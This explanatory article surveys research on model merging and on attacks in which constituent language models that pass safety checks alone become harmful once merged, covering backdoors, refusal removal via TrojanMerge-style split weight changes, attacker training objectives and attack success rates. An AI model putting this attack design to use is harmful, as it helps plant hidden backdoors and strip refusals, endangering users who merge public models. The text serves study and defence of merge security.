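# Malicious behavior that appears only when AI models are merged

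## What is model merging, and when does harm count as coming from the merge?

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, without further training. Weights are the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Each model that goes into the merge is called a constituent. All constituents need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. The merged model is the same size as each constituent and takes the same amount of compute to run.

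Model merging is popular and takes little compute, but an attacker can prepare models that behave well when tested one at a time and produce a harmful model when a user merges them. The merged model may answer dangerous requests or disclose someone's private data, in some attacks only when the input contains a secret phrase. Deciding whether the harm comes from the merge requires knowing what merging does to the weights and how safe merged models are when nobody has tampered with them.

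### Why people merge models

Developers make most specialised language models by fine-tuning a general pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from a field such as medicine or mathematics. Someone who wants both skills could run two models side by side, or gather both datasets and train again. Merging the two models into one instead takes no training data and little computation. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how merging grew from a way of averaging successive snapshots of one training run into a routine part of building language models. Merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards, and toolkits such as MergeKit let people merge models without knowing much about the algorithms.

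People often merge models made by strangers. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, held over 1.5 million when *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped it, with more than 100,000 arriving each month. A few months later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million. The atlas found that merged language models are frequently more popular than the models that went into them. Over half of the models had no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, and publishers named the model it was derived from for fewer than 30%. People choose which models to merge mainly for their skills. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese-language mathematics model that its makers built from community fine-tunes on Hugging Face, picked for their Japanese and their mathematical reasoning.

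### What happens to the weights

Subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model and the result is a task vector: a list with one entry per weight, recording how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction. Merging adds the task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on back to the base in chosen proportions:

merged = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The person merging the models sets each merging coefficient λ. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a medical model and 0.48 in a mathematical one, the task vectors hold +0.06 and −0.02 at that position, and coefficients of one half give a merged weight of 0.52. A contributor who uploads a model can't set the coefficients and usually doesn't know which other models will be merged with it, which is a serious practical obstacle for an attacker.

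When two networks are trained from scratch, the units inside each layer end up in an arbitrary order, so averaging the networks mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning from a common base preserves the order and keeps the models close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound that shows why closeness helps. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss of their average (loss being the error that training tries to reduce) exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Small fine-tuning changes keep the distance small, so averaging adds little loss. But this applies only to the tasks on which somebody measures the loss, so a merged model can keep a low loss on medicine and mathematics while its answers to dangerous requests change.

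Merging algorithms differ in how they set the coefficients and in what they do to the task vectors beforehand. Plain averaging takes the mean of the constituents' weights, so with n models every coefficient is 1/n and each contributor's changes shrink as more models join. Task Arithmetic (Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose the coefficients. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) says they are usually set to 0.3 for every task vector, regardless of the number of models. This setting works well for models from different domains, while plain averaging works better for models from the same domain. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) merges two models at a time. It moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc, because the straight-line average of two vectors that point in different directions tends to be too short. For closely related models, the arc and the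 straight line are nearly the same.

TIES and DARE try to stop task vectors from interfering with one another. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TIES in three steps. It resets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero, decides for each weight whether the positive or the negative changes dominate, and then averages only the changes with that sign. If three models' changes to a weight are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.3, the positive changes dominate and the merged change is +0.25, before any overall scaling. DARE deletes entries of each task vector at random with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about nine changes in ten disappear and the rest grow tenfold, so the expected value of each change stays the same. The resulting vectors can then be merged with Task Arithmetic or TIES. Under all these methods, part of a stranger's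 changes to the weights ends up in the merged model.

### Backdoors, refusals and how researchers count them

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker builds into a model, and its trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary quality tests don't reveal the backdoor. In one example from *BadMerging*, an image classifier labels a speed-limit sign as a stop sign whenever the picture contains the trigger. In a language model, the trigger can be a single rare word.

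The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behavior occurs. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger. For harmful requests, ASR is the share that the model answers harmfully, often as judged by a second language model. AdvBench, a test set used throughout this literature, has 520 such requests.

Refusal training keeps the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests low. Developers show a chat model examples of requests it should decline, and often train it further on people's ratings of its answers, until it refuses dangerous or privacy-violating requests. Here, "aligned" means only that a model refuses such requests. Zhe, Tan and colleagues argue in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) that this training often suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. What the model learned in pretraining is still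 in the weights, and a merge that disturbs the suppression could bring it out.

### Inherited and merge-activated behavior

Running each constituent model alone on the inputs that make the merged model misbehave shows where the harm came from. If a constituent already misbehaves, the merged model inherited the fault, and if that fault is a backdoor, it is an inherited backdoor. If no constituent misbehaves, the behavior is merge-activated. The test has to use the attacker's own inputs, including any trigger, because a conventional backdoored model also appears normal without its trigger. A constituent in a merge-activated attack behaves normally on its own even when given the trigger.

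Work on inherited backdoors has mostly aimed to make them survive merging. Merging multiplies the attacker's task vector by a coefficient, and a small coefficient can make the backdoor ineffective. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) of existing attacks on image classifiers fell below 20% after merging. They then trained a backdoor to work at both large and small coefficients, and a single backdoored constituent gave an ASR above 90%, even on tasks supplied by other contributors. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked language models. On Llama-3-8B, their ASR after merging was between about 92% and 100% across four merging algorithms, and the model they uploaded had an ASR of 100% before merging. A standard backdoor fell from 100% to zero in the same merges. *RogueMerge*, a later paper with the same first author as *BadMerging*,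 also uses one malicious constituent, but covers jailbreaking, prompt injection and the extraction of hidden system prompts as well as backdoors. Its average ASR was 100% for backdoors and 77% for jailbreak prompts resembling those in the attacker's training set, compared with 0% and 2% in clean merges. The *Merge Hijacking* backdoor scored 0% in the same tests, so survival evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the *RogueMerge* attacks other than the backdoor are unconditional by default, so a defender who tests the right kind of prompt measures the same success rate that the attacker exploits.

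Merge-activated behavior has a stricter requirement, and researchers have tried to produce it with three arrangements of constituent models. In one, an attacker publishes several models that are each harmless alone but designed to work together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, used a method called MergeBackdoor to build backdoors this way, and Li and colleagues used TrojanMerge to remove refusals from the merged model. The victim has to choose the attacker's models as a set, which is a demanding condition.

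An attacker can also publish one planted model and let users choose what to merge it with. The planted model must behave well when released but become harmful after merging with a benign model that the attacker has never seen. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *All-in-One*. They point out that users often merge public fine-tunes of the same base model, so a planted model would have many possible partners.

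In the remaining arrangement, one constituent has learned personally identifiable information (PII), such as a named person's email address or phone number, and refuses requests for it. The attacker contributes a model whose fine-tuning weakens such refusals, so the merged model may reveal the data. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (2025) describes such an attack. It fits the definition of merge-activated behavior less strictly, because the attacker's model already complies with requests for private data before the merge, and anyone who checked its refusals would notice. The disclosure still requires the merge, since the model with the data refuses to reveal it and the attacker's model never learned it.

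### How safe are ordinary merges?

Few models refuse every harmful request, so a claim that planted weights caused the harm needs a comparison with merges of models that nobody has tampered with. Zhe and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. They took six aligned chat models (two sizes of Llama 2, plus Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma), fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics, and merged the five versions of each model in all ten possible pairs. Merging alone did not undo the refusals that these models had from their bases. On AdvBench's harmful requests, with no jailbreak, the average attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that got a harmful answer, was zero for both Llama 2 families and at most 0.04 for any other.

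Before planting anything in their models, Li and colleagues ran a similar check on models with more varied histories. For each family, they merged a safety-aligned chat model with an instruction-tuned relative. The figures are the percentage of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer.

| Family | Chat model alone | Instruction-tuned model alone | Their merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
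| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

The merged models have ASRs close to those of their parents. The Llama 3 merge is worse than either parent, but it answers only about six more of the 520 requests than the weaker one. The Mistral merge and both of its parents each answer nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. An ASR of 25% after a merge is therefore hard to interpret without the parents' ASRs.

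Clean merges comply with harmful requests more often when the tests are harder. In *RogueMerge*, clean merges that included a model fine-tuned for safety complied with 1–3% of one set of jailbreak prompts and 18–36% of prompts from other sources, depending on the merging algorithm. Zhe and colleagues searched for text suffixes that would jailbreak merged models in general. These suffixes succeeded 61–89% of the time on merges and 27–51% of the time on individual fine-tuned models. The comparison is skewed toward higher rates on merges because the search used merged models. Still, it suggests that near-zero compliance with plainly worded harmful requests is weak evidence that a merge is safe.

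All these merges had constituents with at least some refusal training. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) studied merges in which one constituent lacked it. They found that popular merging methods transfer misalignment along with expertise, so one unaligned model can make the merged model misaligned even when the other constituents are aligned. Wang and colleagues treat this effect as already well studied. The harm is inherited, since the unaligned constituent would fail a safety test by itself.

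Merging an aligned model with its own unaligned base has a milder effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their bases. Scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, dropped to around the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Merging with earlier weights can also improve safety if those weights were safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the safety loss caused by fine-tuning.

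Harmless specialist models can also interfere with each other when merged. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes a merge of two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one fine-tuned to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and the other to refuse harmful ones. Refusal overwrote the ability to recognize harmful prompts, although no attacker was involved. Investigators must rule out this kind of accidental interference before blaming a merged model's failure on planted weights.

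## How can harmless models add up to a harmful one?

Under one simple assumption, they can't. Let a harm score measure how strongly a model leans toward a harmful answer to some input, and call the model harmful when its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the score is linear in the weights: a constant, plus each weight times a fixed number. Then the score of a weighted average of two models is the same weighted average of their scores. With s as model A's share of the merge,

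h(sθ_A + (1 − s)θ_B) = s·h(θ_A) + (1 − s)·h(θ_B)

If A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4, every mixture scores between 0.2 and 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. Geometrically, the safe weights form a convex set, so the straight line between any two safe points stays inside it. Mixtures of any number of safe models are therefore safe too. This also holds when a tester checks many harmful inputs, because the weights that are safe on all of them form the overlap of several convex sets, which is itself convex.

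The guarantee covers only weighted averages, and merging algorithms don't always compute one. In terms of whole models instead of task vectors, the merging formula becomes

merged = (1 − λ₁ − … − λₙ)·base + λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ

As long as the coefficients are positive and sum to at most one, the merged model is a weighted average that includes the base model, so the base must be safe too. If they sum to more than one, the base's share becomes negative and small scores can add up to a large one. For example, if the base scores 0 and four constituents each score 0.45, Task Arithmetic with the usual coefficient of 0.3 gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.54, which is over the threshold. TIES can break the guarantee by deleting a small change that offsets a large one. If the base's weights are zero and the score is the sum of two weights, a model with weights (0.6, −0.3) scores 0.3, and trimming the smaller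 change raises the score to 0.6.

Still, if the score is linear in the weights and nothing is trimmed, the merged model can't score above the base when no constituent does and all the coefficients are positive. To get harm from constituents that show none, the attacker needs a score that depends nonlinearly on the weights.

### The smallest example

Harmless models can add up to a harmful one even in a network with two layers and one weight in each. The first layer multiplies its input by a and the second multiplies the result by b, so an input of 1 produces a × b. Suppose that product is the harm score and the threshold stays at 0.5. Model A has weights (2, 0) and model B has weights (0, 2), so both score 0. Their average has weights (1, 1) and scores 1, because A contributes a nonzero first weight and B a nonzero second weight. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues compare inherited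 harm to sewage in beer, and merge-activated harm to Mentos dropped into Coke.

When A has share s, the merged weights are 2s and 2(1 − s), so the score is 4s(1 − s). It exceeds 0.5 only when s is between about 0.15 and 0.85.

| Merge | Weights | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, equal shares | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 90% A, 10% B | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.36 |
| A, B and a third model at (0, 0), equal shares | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.44 |
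| A and B by Task Arithmetic, coefficients 0.3, base at (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 |

The attack therefore needs a substantial share of both models in the merge. A supplies the first layer and B the second, so if either model dominates, the other's layer almost disappears. Li and colleagues saw the attack weaken similarly in real language models when one constituent dominated the merge.

Merging can also pass on a backdoor that one constituent already has. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolated ordinary backdoors in image classifiers by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored one trained for the same task. Adding more of this difference to a clean model sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR) and preserved accuracy. The backdoored constituent already contains all of this difference, whereas in the two-weight network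 the harm is absent from both constituents and greatest halfway between them.

Adding harmless models to a plain average also weakens the two-weight harm faster than it weakens an inherited backdoor. Averaging n models multiplies the backdoor's changes by 1/n. The two-weight harm is a product of two contributions that both shrink, so with n − 2 bystanders at (0, 0) its score falls to 4/n², and a single bystander brings it below the threshold of 0.5. Under Task Arithmetic with fixed coefficients, a bystander has no effect because its task vector is zero. The score is then 4λ², which passes 0.5 when the coefficient λ is above about 0.35.

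On a graph of a against b, the safe region lies below the curve a × b = 0.5. A and B are both inside it, but the line between them crosses the curve. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar geometry for language models, with the safe region defined as all weights whose safety loss stays within a set limit. It proves that a model can turn unsafe on merging only if its distance from the region's edge is no more than the largest shift that merging can cause. Model A meets this condition, since it is about 0.25 from the edge and an equal merge with B moves it by 1.41. Being near the edge isn't sufficient, because if the region were convex, averaging two safe models would always produce a safe one.

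### The attacker's objective

An attacker has to find suitable weights in a network with billions of them, and does so by training. Zhan and colleagues write the goal for one released model as a sum of losses. Adapted to n constituents, the attacker's task is to minimize

L_ben(θ₁) + … + L_ben(θₙ) + μ·L_mal(merge(θ₁, …, θₙ))

The benign loss L_ben is applied to each constituent model as released and is low when that model behaves well. The malicious loss L_mal is applied to the merged model and is low when it misbehaves in the way the attacker intends. The number μ sets the balance between the two losses.

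To create a backdoor, Wang and colleagues train the constituent models to label triggered inputs correctly, while training a trial merge of those models to give the same inputs the attacker's label. Both parts of the training also include clean inputs, because users would discard a merge that had lost its normal skills.

If the harm score were linear in the weights, keeping each constituent harmless would conflict with making their average harmful, because lowering every constituent's score would also lower the merge's score. In a nonlinear network, the two goals can be compatible because the benign and malicious terms apply at different points in weight space.

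An attacker who releases only one model can't compute the real merge, because the partner is unknown. During training, Zhan and colleagues replace it with an approximation:

merge ≈ base + α(θ − base) + noise

They shrink the planted model's task vector by a merge ratio α and replace the partner's changes with random noise. In the two-weight network, let B be the public base model and A the planted one, so that A's task vector is (2, −2). Adding half of that vector to B's weights, (0, 2), gives the harmful point (1, 1), so shrinking the planted changes is enough to cause the harm.

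### Cross-task linearity

Ordinary fine-tuned models seldom combine in this explosive way. Part of the explanation is a regularity that Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, named cross-task linearity. It concerns a network's features, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. When two models come from the same pretrained model, the features of their merge are often close to the average of their own features on the same input:

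f(sθ_A + (1 − s)θ_B) ≈ s·f(θ_A) + (1 − s)·f(θ_B)

This is the linear equation from the convexity argument, except that it applies to features instead of the harm score and holds only approximately.

In image classifiers and T5 language models, Zhou and colleagues compared the merged model's features with the average of its constituents' features. The two had nearly the same direction and length, even where the constituents' features differed. They also fed the average of two models' features into the later layers of the pretrained model, and the resulting network could perform both tasks. Averaged features can therefore carry two skills, which helps explain why merging works.

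Pretraining seems to be the main cause. In a small image network, Zhou and colleagues found that longer pretraining improved the approximation, while the length of fine-tuning mattered less. *SyMerge* (2024) reports high similarity for an image model paired with models for seven other tasks. For language models, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98 between merged and averaged features, where 1 means the same direction. A cosine of 0.93 is an angle of about 22 degrees, so the features can still differ somewhat. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) found that the parts inside a language model follow the rule more closely than the whole model does.

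The size of the departure has an upper limit. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, who use cross-task linearity to repair backdoored merges, show that it is at most

s(1 − s) × K × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖² / 2

where K limits how sharply the features curve as the weights change. The limit is highest at equal shares and grows with the distance between the models. The two-weight network reaches it exactly. Its curvature is 1 and the squared distance between A and B is 8, which gives 4s(1 − s), the whole harm score.

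### How new behavior can still appear

A merged model can behave in a new way even when its features are exactly the average of the original models' features, because a language model turns its final numbers into a choice among words. Suppose two aligned models can begin their answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "Sure". Each word gets a raw score, and an exponential formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

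| Model | Sorry | Unfortunately | Sure | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 2% |
| Exact average of the scores | 5 | 5 | 6 | 58% |

Both models nearly always refuse, but they usually begin the refusal with different words. Averaging the models splits the probability of refusing between those two words, so "Sure", the second most likely first word in both models, becomes the most likely. The first word then influences the rest of the answer.

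Zhou and colleagues proved that merging two models gives no higher loss than the originals if features average exactly, the two models have equal loss, and the loss is convex in the outputs. This doesn't always rule out a harmful merge of harmless models, because the usual training loss rewards one particular word. If that word is "Sorry", model A has a low loss and model B a high one, so their losses aren't equal. The theorem does apply when both models favor the same refusal about equally. Accidental harmful merges appear to be rare for plainly worded requests, since ordinary merges of aligned chat models refused nearly all such requests in tests by Zhe and colleagues.

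The part of the features that doesn't average is another possible source of new behavior. Zhu measured a closely related quantity by running the same prompt through the base model, the base with task vector A, the base with task vector B, and the base with both. The cross-term is what remains after simple addition:

cross-term = (both) − (A only) − (B only) + (base)

The cross-term grows roughly with the product of the two merging coefficients. If the base of the two-weight network is (0, 0), the harm score consists entirely of this term. In Zhu's small language models, most of the cross-term at each layer came from earlier layers, and the late layers each amplified it by about 8%. When Zhu removed it early in the network, the later layers rebuilt it almost completely.

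But the cross-term did not explain why some merges lost their skills. When Zhu removed it from merges that had collapsed on coding and mathematics tests, their performance did not recover. Zhu attributes the collapse to the separate effects of the task vectors, so ordinary failures don't seem to work like the two-weight network. Zhu makes no claims about safety behavior, and planted harm could still depend on the cross-term.

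An attacker can also train the models to depart from linearity. Cross-task linearity has been observed in ordinary fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it may not hold for arbitrary networks. The malicious loss trains the merged model to do something its constituents don't, while the benign losses keep the constituents normal. A backdoor needs this difference only on triggered inputs, so high similarity on ordinary test data doesn't rule out a large departure from linearity on those inputs.

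*Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* (2025) proves a limit on merging algorithms that use only the models' weights and no data. For some learning problems, given any such algorithm and any two different models, one can choose two datasets so that each model does almost perfectly on its own dataset but the merged model does badly on the two combined. The datasets don't conflict, because another model could do well on both. So no algorithm can guarantee a good merge from weights alone. But the theorem is about lost skills, and either model may already do badly on the other's dataset before merging. It doesn't show that every such algorithm can turn two models that are safe on the same inputs into an unsafe one.

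### How far the comparison with secret sharing goes

Splitting harm among several models resembles secret sharing, a cryptographic method for dividing a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. For example, to split the digit 7 between two people, a dealer gives the first a random digit, say 9, and the second the digit that makes the sum end in 7, here 8. Together they can add 9 and 8 to get 17, whose last digit is the secret. Whatever the secret is, each share alone is equally likely to be any digit, so it reveals nothing.

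TrojanMerge, the method of Li and colleagues, comes closest to this scheme. They first work out a change ΔW to the weights that would remove a model's refusals. They then hide a different change ΔUᵢ in each of n constituents, under the condition

ΔU₁ + … + ΔUₙ = n·ΔW

Averaging divides the sum by n, which leaves exactly the planned change, ΔW, in the merged model. By the convexity argument, merging can produce new harm only because the model's answers depend nonlinearly on the weights.

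Unlike a share in cryptographic secret sharing, a constituent model can reveal evidence of the hidden change. After Li and colleagues hid a change in the Llama 2 chat model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3%, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.8% to 39.2%. Someone with the original model could notice both changes. Even if a constituent passes every behavioral test, its full weights are available, so an inspector can subtract the base model's weights and study the difference. Secret sharing comes with a proof that a single share contains no information about the secret. TrojanMerge has no such proof, because its training objective covers only whether the constituents keep their refusals and skills.

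Recovery is also less exact than with cryptographic shares. Unequal merging coefficients can still produce a harmful model, though a less harmful one, whereas adding nine tenths of one share to one tenth of the other would give a meaningless number. The person merging the models doesn't know there is anything to recover and chooses the coefficients for other reasons. The comparison fails entirely when only one model is planted, because the other model contains no share.

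## What happened when researchers built sets of models that turn harmful together?

Researchers have built sets of models that turn harmful when merged in three ways. Wang and colleagues hid a backdoor that needs a trigger. Li and colleagues split up a weight change that removes refusals, so their merged models answer plainly worded harmful requests. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a similar attack using adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a base model. All three methods produced merged models that misbehaved at high rates, but the methods differed much more in how safe the parts were before merging. Some parts behaved like ordinary models, while two of the models Li and colleagues planted answered at least eight times as many harmful requests as the originals.

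### A backdoor that works only after merging

MergeBackdoor trains the constituent models to respond normally to the trigger, and trains a trial merge of them, which Wang and colleagues call a shadow merge, to respond harmfully. The shadow merge's weights are computed from those of the constituents, so training can correct its errors only by changing the constituents. In an equal average of two models, raising a weight by 0.02 in one constituent raises the merged weight by 0.01. Because this relation is fixed, training can trace the merge's errors back to each constituent. Every update combines a correction for the constituent's own errors with one for the merge's. Wang and colleagues recompute the shadow merge after each batch of examples. If they waited for a full pass through the data, they would spend most of that pass correcting an outdated merge.

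The researchers tried the method on a Vision Transformer (ViT), which classifies images; BERT, a small language model often fine-tuned to classify text; and two large language models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. The six image datasets (CIFAR10, MNIST, EuroSAT, GTSRB, Weather and MLBD) include everyday objects, handwritten digits, satellite photographs and traffic signs. The six text datasets (IMDb, AG News, WOS, MATCC, SST-2 and Banking) include film reviews, news stories and bank customers' questions. The researchers merged the ViT models in pairs, such as the CIFAR10 model with the MNIST model, and did the same with the BERT models, such as IMDb with AG News.

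Every constituent had an attack success rate (ASR) at the level of random guessing before merging, but the merged models had an ASR of nearly 1.0, so they gave almost every triggered input the attacker's label. Wang and colleagues also report that the constituents and the merged models were about as accurate on clean inputs as normally trained ones.

Even a clean model has an ASR above zero, about the same as random guessing. If the attacker's label for MNIST is "three", about a tenth of the triggered images show a three, and a clean model labels them that way. On IMDb, which has only positive and negative reviews, a clean model gives the attacker's label about half the time. A backdoor can therefore raise the ASR tenfold on MNIST but can at most double it on IMDb.

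These constituents meet the strict definition of merge-activated behavior because the tests before merging included the trigger. Detectors that examined each constituent separately also did not find the backdoor.

The attack also doesn't depend on one merging algorithm. Wang and colleagues used plain averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and varied the weighting of the models, the overall scaling and the share of changes that TIES and DARE delete. The attack success rate could stay high wherever the merged model still did its normal tasks well, and those are the settings users look for.

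The backdoor also survived when Wang and colleagues merged planted ViT and BERT pairs with clean models. In the two-weight network, adding one clean model to a plain average brought the harm below the threshold, so joint training seems to leave a wider margin above the threshold than that example does. Wang and colleagues also studied which layers matter by merging only the layers that training had changed most, or only the others.

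The attack takes little computing to prepare. Wang and colleagues say training takes about five hours for a pair of image or text classifiers and about a day per dataset for the large language models, on a machine with two graphics processors. But they count an attack as successful when the merged model predicts the attacker's label, and mislabeling a film review is very different from answering dangerous requests in a chat. MergeBackdoor also has no effect until someone supplies the trigger.

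### Splitting up the removal of refusals

TrojanMerge has no trigger. Each model to be merged carries a hidden change, ΔUᵢ, and merging combines these into ΔW, the planned change that removes refusals. Li and colleagues estimate ΔW by comparing the model's gradients on safe and unsafe inputs.

All the changes go into one matrix in each layer, the up-projection, which widens the signal in the feed-forward part of the network. If x is the input to this matrix and Uᵢ is the matrix in model i, the original model computes Uᵢx and the planted model computes (Uᵢ − ΔUᵢ)x. The hidden changes must satisfy three constraints, one of which is that they average to ΔW. Training enforces this constraint exactly.

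To keep each constituent safe, Li and colleagues want the hidden change to leave the direction of the signal alone when the request is harmful. They ask for

|cos(ΔUᵢx, Uᵢx)| ≈ 1

which means that ΔUᵢx lies along the same line as Uᵢx. Subtracting it then makes the signal longer or shorter without turning it, unless the change is so large that it reverses the signal. The idea is that a model which still "points" the same way on a harmful request will still refuse it.

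To keep each constituent competent, they want the hidden change to be perpendicular to the weights that remain after it, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers:

⟨ΔUᵢ, Uᵢ − ΔUᵢ⟩ = 0

This condition doesn't obviously protect a model's skills. By Pythagoras' theorem, it implies that ΔUᵢ can't be larger than Uᵢ, but it still allows a change half the size of Uᵢ, which could do a lot of damage.

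There is a more serious difficulty with the safety constraint. Constituents that come from the same base have similar weights, so suppose that U₁x and U₂x point the same way. With two constituents, the hidden changes must have the form

ΔU₁ = ΔW + D and ΔU₂ = ΔW − D

where D is a disguise that cancels out in the average. If both hidden changes lie along the original signal, then so does their sum, 2ΔW. The merged model's signal would then keep its line too, and the merge would pass the same test that is supposed to keep the constituents safe.

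Suppose the original signal is (1, 0) in both models and the planned change turns it to (1, −0.5), an angle of about 27 degrees. The hidden changes must add up to (0, 1). If the models share this equally, both signals turn by 27 degrees. If one model carries none of it, the other's signal turns by 45 degrees. Lengthening one signal reduces its angle but shortens the other signal, which increases the other's angle. However the attacker divides the change, the signal in at least one model turns by 27 degrees or more. This follows from the same convexity argument as before. The signals within a given angle of the original (below 90 degrees) form a convex set, so the average of signals in that set is also in the set.

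So when the source weights are closely aligned, all three constraints can hold exactly only if ΔW lengthens, shortens or reverses the signal on harmful requests. That might be enough to stop refusals, since later layers respond to length as well as direction, but the safety constraint is based on a different assumption. In practice, Li and colleagues enforce only the sum constraint exactly. The safety and skill constraints are losses that training minimizes, so they are not fully met when the constraints conflict.

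In the researchers' own trials, training for safety conflicted with training for skills. Constituent models trained only for safety lost most of their abilities. When they were trained only for skills, the attack was no longer hidden, and each model behaved as if part of ΔW had been added to it. The final method is a compromise between the two goals.

### How safe were the constituents?

Li and colleagues tested TrojanMerge on three model families. In each, they planted hidden changes in a safety-aligned chat model and in an instruction-tuned relative: Tulu 2 for Llama 2, Tulu 3 for Llama 3 and OpenChat 3.5 for Mistral. The evidence therefore comes from three planted pairs, although they count nine models by including the three unmodified base models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests before and after planting.

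| Family | Chat model | Instruction-tuned model | Merge of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 3.1 → 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 → 23.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 | 24.0 → 85.4 |

The merged models clearly became dangerous, but the claim that their constituents stayed about as safe as the originals is much weaker. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the Mistral instruction-tuned model, whose attack success rate rose by about four points. But the Llama 2 chat model went from about 16 harmful answers to 137, and the Llama 3 chat model from 5 to 121. Only the Llama 3 instruction-tuned model was safe both before and after planting. The two Mistral models barely changed, but they were already answering more than a fifth of the requests.

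So no pair consists of two models that refuse nearly everything. But each merge also gave harmful answers to requests that neither of its constituents answered harmfully. The planted Llama 2 constituents gave 137 and 151 harmful answers, which cover at most 288 requests. Their merge answered 374 requests harmfully, so at least 86 of them got a harmful answer only from the merge. The same subtraction gives at least 284 requests for Llama 3 and 188 for Mistral. TrojanMerge produces a good deal of merge-activated behavior, but its constituents are often visibly less safe too.

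A reviewer who knows that Llama 2's chat model normally answers 3% of these requests would be alarmed to see the planted Llama 2 model answer 26.3%. A repository that applies one fixed limit to all models might not flag it, because a limit that admits the unmodified Mistral chat model, which answers 25.0%, would need to be only slightly higher to admit the planted model too.

The hidden changes also damaged the models' general knowledge. These are scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in percent.

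| Family | Chat model | Instruction-tuned model | Merge of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 46.8 → 39.2 | 51.7 → 41.5 | 50.8 → 40.9 |
| Llama 3 | 65.6 → 57.1 | 65.0 → 59.7 | 65.2 → 58.2 |
| Mistral | 64.1 → 48.1 | 64.1 → 49.7 | 61.2 → 53.1 |

Li and colleagues call the loss in the constituents minimal, which is hard to accept for Mistral. Its chat model started 39 points above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, and it lost 16 of those points. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6–17% in the constituents, which is easier to overlook.

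The Mistral merge scored higher on MMLU than either of its planted constituents. This fits a disguise that cancels in the average, because both ΔW and D lower each constituent's score, while only ΔW lowers the merge's. The Llama merges scored between their constituents, so the pattern isn't general. For both Mistral and Llama, planted merges scored 7 to 10 points below clean merges of the same models. This loss would deter some of the intended victims, since people mostly merge models to gain skills and many choose them by benchmark scores.

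### The settings behind the high scores

Where Li and colleagues don't specify the merge settings, they tried the available combinations and reported the results from the one that made the merged model most harmful. A user would choose settings for other reasons, so these results are close to the attacker's best case.

| Merging algorithm | ASR of the Llama 2 merge (%) | ASR of the Llama 3 merge (%) | ASR of the Mistral merge (%) |
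|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |
| TIES | 66.0 | 88.1 | 83.1 |
| DARE | 76.9 | 80.1 | 74.2 |
| KnOTS | 60.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

KnOTS rewrites the task vectors in a shared set of directions before another algorithm merges them. It reduced the average attack success rate the most, to 73.6%, compared with 79.4% for Task Arithmetic. With favorable settings, the choice of algorithm makes little difference.

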